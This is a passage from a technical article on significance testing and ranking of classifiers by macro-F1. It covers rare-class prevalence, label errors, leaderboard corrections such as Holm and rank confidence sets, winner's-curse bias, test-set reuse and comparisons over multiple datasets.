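| 10% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 5.4% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The ranking of the two systems reverses at a prevalence of about 5.4%. When the class is rare, the many other items produce more false alarms relative to correct predictions, so the cautious system scores higher. With 10,000 test items, the difference would be highly significant at both 10% and 1% prevalence, but in opposite directions, and each result would be correct for its own class mix.

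This matters because people who build test sets often add rare-class items to have enough of them. A researcher who knows the class mix in the intended use can weight each class's items to match it, as with the extra class-3 items in the previous section. In a bootstrap, the weights go into every resample. This correction assumes that error rates within each class are the same in the test set and the intended use, which may not hold. If a hospital sees fewer cases of a disease because it sees them earlier, those cases may also be harder to recognise.

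### Wrong labels

Both tests treat the test set's labels as correct. A wrong label matters most in a rare class, partly because the class has few items and partly because it can receive mislabeled items from larger classes. If annotators mislabel 2% of the 150 class-1 items as class 3, class 3 appears to have 13 items, three of them wrong. A classifier that identifies every item's true class would then have an F1 of only 0.87 on class 3.

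One labeling error is enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. B's lead depends on two items labeled class 3, which B assigns to class 3 and A assigns to class 1. If one of them really belongs to class 1, A's macro-F1 becomes 0.768 and B's 0.767. A permutation test or bootstrap cannot detect this because both reuse the same labels. The easiest check is to have someone relabel the five discordant items without seeing which system gave which label.

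Gören and colleagues found 17 foods in eight groups whose members had identical nutrient values but different classes. The official classes also depend on ingredients and manufacturing, so no system given only nutrient values can get them all right. In other tasks, experts disagree, and sometimes no correct label exists. Anglin notes that researchers may then prefer not to treat the human label as decisive, and can instead report positive agreement, which is twice the number of items that both the system and the human put in a class, divided by the sum of the numbers each put there. This is the same formula as F1, so a researcher can keep the score and the test, but the conclusion becomes that one system agrees more with these annotators than another does.

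### Test sets that are not random samples

Few test sets are random samples from any population. Researchers collect the data they can get, such as posts from one website or scans from one hospital, and often filter it. Reimers and Gurevych call sampling from a population an idealisation, because for most tasks researchers label one finite dataset and have to use it for everything.

One view is that a significance test has no meaning if the test items do not reasonably represent the population in which people will use the model. Baygin and colleagues write that an estimate of future performance is meaningful only under that condition. Without it, a p-value describes a population that nobody can identify, and a narrow interval gives a false impression of precision. The objection also applies to the permutation test, although that test is not defined in terms of a population. Shuffling is justified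 in a medical trial because the researcher assigns treatments at random, but nobody assigns labels to classifiers at random. Once the classifiers are fixed, the only randomness in the comparison comes from drawing the items.

A second form of the objection comes from Anglin's distinction between a corpus that samples the texts a classifier will meet and one that contains all of them. If an archive has 200 documents and the only purpose is to sort those 200, then B's macro F1 is higher than A's on every document of interest taken together, and there is no larger population to infer about.

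The opposing view is that a test still sets a useful minimum standard. If a system's lead would often disappear on another sample of similar items, that lead gives little reason to expect one on a different kind of item. Gören and colleagues use tests in this limited way. They report corrected p-values but state that these do not show whether the result would carry over to another dataset.

This defence works better for non-significant results than for significant ones. The p-value of 0.5 for A and B is a good reason not to claim that B is better anywhere, whether or not the 200 items are a random sample. A p-value of 0.001 would show only that the lead is unlikely to come from chance in sampling similar items. To support a broader claim, a researcher needs test sets from several sources, and the number of sources then limits the evidence in the same way as the number of seeds or authors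 does.

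## Does a significant difference justify a higher rank on a benchmark?

A benchmark leaderboard ranks systems by their scores on a shared test set. A significance test on systems A and B can support at most the claim that one has the higher population macro-F1, but a system's rank depends on how it compares with every other system on the list.

Even with only two systems, the ranking depends on the metric. B ranks above A on macro-F1 and below A on accuracy, and neither difference is significant. B's macro-F1 lead depends on two class-3 items that it labelled correctly and A did not. If B had mislabelled one of them as A did, its lead would be 1.1 points, and if it had mislabelled both, it would trail by 1.3 points.

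According to *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks*, a 2008 challenge on obesity and 15 related diseases ranked systems by macro F1 over up to four labels per disease, although two of the labels had very few examples. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a contest to detect early cancer in the oesophagus in which one team led on the official score and another on the area under the precision-recall curve.

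### Testing every pair

Twenty systems form 190 pairs. If all twenty are equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level will produce nine or ten false differences on average, or fewer if the test is conservative, as the bootstrap is for systems that seldom disagree.

The false findings come from comparing systems at the top and bottom of the list. If the scores are normal and equally correlated, the best and worst of twenty equally good systems differ on average by 2.6 times the standard error of a difference, and the chance of at least one significant pair is 92%. With the standard error of 0.031 from the worked example, that average gap is 8.2 points of macro F1, more than the 6.1 points that make a single comparison significant. The test's stated error rate holds for a pair that the researcher names in advance, but not for a pair picked from the sorted list because its gap is large.

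### A shared task with five submissions

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for a macro-F1 leaderboard, but Nava-Muñoz, Graff and Escalante (2024), in *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions*, reanalysed several contests that used the score. One is the Basque part of VaxxStance 2021, in which systems classified tweets by their stance on vaccination. The test set has 312 tweets: 85 in favour, 92 against and 135 neutral. The organisers averaged F1 over the first two classes only. Three teams sent five submissions:

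| Submission | Score | Lead over the next | Bootstrap p-value for that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordUp, run 1 | 0.573 | 2.7 points | 0.203 |
| WordUp, run 2 | 0.547 | 4.4 points | 0.149 |
| MultiAztertest, run 1 | 0.502 | 7.7 points | 0.033 |
| SQYQP, run 1 | 0.426 | 8.3 points | 0.043 |
| MultiAztertest, run 2 | 0.343 | | |

The one-sided p-values come from the shifted bootstrap. Without correction, seven of the ten pairs differ significantly, but the top three submissions do not differ significantly from one another.

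After a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, the runs do not fall into separate tiers. WordUp's first run ties with MultiAztertest's first run (p = 0.22), which ties with SQYQP (p = 0.066), but WordUp's first run is significantly better than SQYQP (p = 0.005). "Not significantly different" is not transitive, because two gaps that are each too small to detect can add up to one that is large enough. Any set of separate tiers therefore has to split up two tied runs or group two runs that differ significantly.

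Nava-Muñoz and colleagues corrected for fewer tests than they ran. They multiplied the p-values by four for the winner's comparisons, by three for the runner-up's remaining comparisons, and so on, though the table contains ten comparisons.

Ties persist on larger test sets. TASS 2020, a contest on the sentiment of Spanish tweets, had 1,166 to 1,706 test items per country. In each of five countries, the winner led the runner-up by between 0.1 and 1.6 points of macro-F1 and tied with one of its two rivals. In a contest on types of sexism, with 2,208 English test items, 35 of the 45 pairs among the ten best systems were ties before Bonferroni correction, and 43 were ties after it.

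### What the corrections guarantee

Each remedy controls a different kind of error:

| Method | Guarantee at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Holm correction | At most a 5% chance of any false finding |
| Benjamini–Hochberg (false-discovery rate) | On average, at most 5% of the reported differences are false |
| Holm against one system | The Holm guarantee, if the researcher names that system in advance |
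| Simultaneous confidence intervals | A 95% chance that every interval contains its true difference |
| Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks | A 95% chance that every set contains its system's true rank |
| Bootstrap rank frequencies | None |

Holm's method sorts the m p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m−1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It works however the tests depend on one another, which matters here because every comparison uses the same items. Benjamini and Hochberg's method finds more differences, but its usual proof requires independent tests or a certain kind of positive dependence, and pairwise comparisons may not satisfy either condition. It also suits a list of discoveries better than a ranking, where one false difference near the top can change which system appears to have won.

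Comparing each system only with the best one reduces the number of tests from 190 to 19, but correcting for 19 tests is not enough. The researcher learns which system is best only from the scores, so any of the 190 pairs could have been tested. With twenty equal systems, a Bonferroni correction for 19 two-sided tests leaves a 23% chance of at least one false finding, by the same normal calculation. The narrower claim that the top-scoring system is the best is easier to support. The first and second of twenty equal systems are only 1.0 point apart on average in the worked example's terms, and an ordinary two-sided test between them keeps its false-positive rate at or below the nominal level when the scores have equal standard errors and correlations.

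*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), a software package for ranking, builds confidence sets for ranks from simultaneous intervals. It estimates the covariance of the scores, simulates normal errors with that covariance, and records the largest error among all pairwise differences in each simulation, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of this maximum replaces 1.96 in every interval. For twenty equally correlated systems it is about 3.54, which raises the smallest significant lead in the worked example from 6.1 points to 11.0.

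A system's best possible rank is then one plus the number of systems significantly above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number significantly below it. The intervals cover all pairs, so they remain valid even though the researcher learned the order from the data. The package also gives a set that contains all the true top systems with 95% confidence.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, get rank intervals by running a one-sided test in each direction for every pair and applying Holm's correction. For the five VaxxStance submissions this makes 20 tests, of which four survive. The fifth smallest p-value, 0.0039, misses its threshold of 0.0031. The rank intervals are:

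| Submission | Published rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| WordUp, run 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
| WordUp, run 2 | 2 | 1–4 |
| MultiAztertest, run 1 | 3 | 1–4 |
| SQYQP, run 1 | 4 | 2–5 |
| MultiAztertest, run 2 | 5 | 4–5 |

Three of the five submissions could therefore be the best. Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest an indifference margin, so that a system counts as better only if it leads by more than, say, two points. This prevents systems from getting separate ranks for differences that have no practical importance just because the test set is very large.

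All these guarantees assume that the individual p-values are right, and the corrections depend on very small p-values, which a rare class distorts most. When the bootstrap test wrongly favors A over G, although their macro F1 is equal, the result usually stays significant after a Bonferroni correction for 190 pairs, so the correction lowers the error rate for this pair only from about 13% to about 10%.

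A permutation test has the opposite problem. Its p-value cannot go below a minimum set by the number of items on which two systems disagree, so they must disagree on at least 13 items for their difference to stay significant after the same correction. If they differ only in which of ten rare items they find, the difference can never be significant after correction. The test also needs about 3,800 shuffles per pair, since 1,000 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001.

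The guarantee in *csranks* holds only for large samples, which for macro F1 means enough items in every class. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) provides a guarantee for samples of any size, but it requires the researcher to model how the data arise from the true scores and random noise.

### How often the order changes under resampling

Many challenge organisers resample the test set, rank the systems again on each resample and report how often each team comes first. They often summarise the result with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. *Comparative Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Surgical Workflow and Skill Analysis* (2021) reports a mean tau of 0.93 over 1,000 resamples for recognising the phases of an operation, a task scored by F1. That means about 3.5% of pairs of systems changed order on average.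 The two best entries in the original contest had F1 scores of 65.4% and 65.0%, and the organisers declared both winners.

The stability of rankings varies between contests. In *LNQ 2023 challenge* (2024), on outlining lymph nodes in scans, the winner came first in all 1,000 resamples. In the oesophagus contest, the winner came first in 60.0% of resamples and the runner-up in 30.0%.

Nava-Muñoz and colleagues do not report how often each VaxxStance run takes each rank across resamples, but their p-values allow a rough estimate if the resampled differences are symmetric. WordUp's first run would rank first in 74% to 80% of resamples, and the full published ranking would stay the same in 57% to 80%. The two WordUp runs would swap places in about 20%.

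How often a team ranks first in resamples is not the probability that it is truly the best, because resampling starts from observed scores in which the winner is already ahead. If two systems are equally good, the one that happens to lead on the test set will lead in 75% of resamples on average. A reader who takes a frequency of 60% or 75% as good evidence that a team is the best will often be wrong.

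### The winner's score is too high

The top system on a leaderboard usually owes its rank to both quality and chance, so its score overstates its population score, even if each system's score is unbiased. With twenty equally good systems and the worked example's standard error, the top macro F1 exceeds the true value by 4.1 points on average, which is more than B's lead over A.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) illustrate the effect in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* with classifiers that guess the results of 20 coin flips. A single classifier gets at least 90% right with probability 0.0002, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent classifiers does so is 18%. Møllersen and Holsbø also simulated 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on 3,000 items. The best observed accuracy averaged 91.7%, or 91.4% when the classifiers' errors were correlated. A new classifier with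 a true accuracy of about 91.1% would reach 91.7% only one time in ten, so the leaderboard would usually rank it below a less accurate classifier that scored higher by chance.

Rare classes make the bias larger. When only 51 of the 3,000 simulated items were positive and the classifiers had a true AUC of 0.90, the best observed AUC averaged 0.956. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive item a higher score than a random negative one.) The bias was 5.6 points, compared with 1.7 for accuracy.

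Møllersen and Holsbø then looked for a set of true scores that would produce the observed maximum on average. For a 2020 melanoma contest, in which fewer than 2% of the images showed melanoma, this lowered the estimate of the best AUC from 0.949 to 0.899. They acknowledge that their calculation treats the classifiers as independent, which exaggerates the correction. They dispute only the winner's score, not its rank.

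The simplest remedy is to score the winner again on new items. Zeghlache, Brahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* for a contest on changes in eye disease. The winner had a macro F1 of 0.859 on 34 French patients but fell to fifth place on a cohort of five patients from Algeria. The drop is hard to interpret because luck, the different population and scanner, and the noise of a tiny test set could all have contributed.

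### Reused test sets and repeated looks

A significance test assumes that the systems were fixed before anyone saw their test scores. Developers who try many versions and keep those that score well break this assumption, because their choices carry information from the test set into the system. Macro F1 makes such leakage easy on a small test set. Correcting one class-3 item raises A's score by 2.3 points, so a developer with repeated access to the score could work out the labels of the rare items almost one at a time.

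The evidence on how much harm this does is mixed. According to Møllersen and Holsbø, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks in 2019 and found that accuracy fell by around 10%, but the best systems kept their order. Other researchers attribute the stable order to the large number of classes and the similarity of the models. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect a stable order on a three-class task with ten rare items.

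Most contests avoid the problem by hiding the test labels and limiting submissions. The Ladder, an algorithm by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, releases a new public score only if it improves significantly on the team's previous one, so developers cannot adjust their systems to random fluctuations.

Repeatedly checking a leaderboard as results come in causes a related error, even if nobody changes a system. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and computed standard rank intervals at 200 points along the way. At least one interval was wrong in 30% of runs with McNemar's test and 51% with a normal approximation, compared with less than 4% for a single planned look.

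Their alternative uses betting to compare each pair of models. An imaginary gambler stakes part of their money on one model outscoring the other on the next item, and a large fortune is evidence that the model they bet on is better. Under the null hypothesis, the fortune is unlikely ever to grow large, so the researcher can check it at any time. In the same simulation, this method was wrong in 1.6% of runs. It needs a score for each item, so it works for accuracy but not directly for macro F1.

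### Claims of outperformance in medical imaging

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025), Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues asked how often published first places are due to chance. They reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical-imaging conference. Of these, 126 were on classification and 221 on segmentation (outlining structures in images). More than 80% of the papers claimed that a new method did best, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test. For classification, the median gap between the top two methods was one point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images.

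For each paper with enough information, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. For classification, this requires the share of images that both methods got right. Papers rarely report that share, so they used a typical value of 67%, taken from five models on each of 12 other tasks. They combined it with the two published accuracies and the test-set size, started from a prior that favoured neither method, and simulated plausible true accuracies.

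The probability that the first method is not actually better cannot exceed 50%, because it did score higher. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the 43 classification papers and 53% of the 131 segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. Supporting a claim of a one-point accuracy gain would require a test set at least eight times the median size.

The assumption about shared correct answers probably inflates some of these figures. If two methods have accuracies of 95% and 94%, they must both be right on at least 89% of the images, so the assumed 67% is impossible. The study then uses the nearest possible value, 89%, which implies that the two methods never fail on the same image. With 500 images, the probability of a false claim is then about 25%. If the methods shared more of their errors and were both right on 92% of the images, it would be about 16%. The sensitivity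 analysis does not show this effect because the values it tries, 47% and 83%, are also below the minimum.

Even 16% is far from decisive, so the main conclusion still holds. The classification results are for accuracy, and a macro-F1 ranking with a rare class would usually be even less certain. The calculation also leaves out the effects of training seeds and of picking the best of many variants, both of which make a claimed first place less reliable.

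### Ranking over many datasets

Janez Demšar's 2006 paper *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* treats each dataset as one observation. For two classifiers it recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on their scores. For more than two, it ranks the classifiers on each dataset, averages the ranks, and uses the Friedman test to ask whether the averages differ more than chance would allow. If they do, the Nemenyi test declares two of k classifiers different when their average ranks over N datasets are further apart than

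q · √(k(k+1) / 6N)

where q depends on k and is 2.73 for five classifiers and 3.54 for twenty.

This approach needs no variance formula for macro F1, and it addresses the broader question of which method does better on new datasets. But it needs many datasets. With twenty systems and ten datasets, two systems' average ranks must differ by 9.4 places for the difference to be significant. As in the sign test over classes, a lead of 0.1 points also counts as much as a lead of 10.

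Alessio Benavoli, Giorgio Corani and Francesca Mangili criticised the Nemenyi step in 2016 because its result for two classifiers depends on which others are in the comparison. Suppose A beats B on ten datasets and B beats A on ten others. Three further systems score between them wherever A wins, and below both wherever B wins. A's average rank is then 1.5 and B's is 3.0. The difference of 1.5 exceeds the threshold of 1.36 for five classifiers and 20 datasets, so A counts as significantly better, although each won on half the datasets. They recommend testing each pair separately with the Wilcoxon or sign test and then correcting for multiple comparisons. In 2017 Demšar joined Benavoli and Corani in recommending Bayesian comparisons instead of significance tests.

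The choice of unit of analysis can matter more than the choice of test. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate unit, each model had its own rank. When they treated the subjects as units, the rank intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth.

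### Choosing without a test

A ranking may not need a significance test. Someone choosing between A and B with no other information and equal costs should choose the one with the higher score on the metric that matters. The bootstrap and the normal approximation both give B a one-sided p-value of about 0.15, which, with no prior preference, corresponds to roughly an 85% chance that B has the higher population macro F1. Refusing to choose until p falls below 0.05 would not improve the decision. Picking the top-scoring of twenty systems does no harm if all twenty are in fact equal.

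This argument holds for choosing a system, but rankings have other uses. Researchers cite first place as evidence that a method works, and others then spend time building on it. Choosing B over A also often has drawbacks, for example if B is slower or if a hospital already uses A and would have to replace it. A rank interval shows these readers how uncertain the ranking is, and they can still choose the top system.

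Sorting systems by observed score also does not always give the best estimate of their order, because some scores are noisier than others. In the earlier pair with an equal F1 of 0.6 on a class, the system that predicts the class less often has a standard error about 1.4 times as large. Among many equally good systems of both types, those that predict the class less often will take most of the top and bottom places. A better estimate would move each score towards the average, with noisier scores moving further, which can change which system ranks first.
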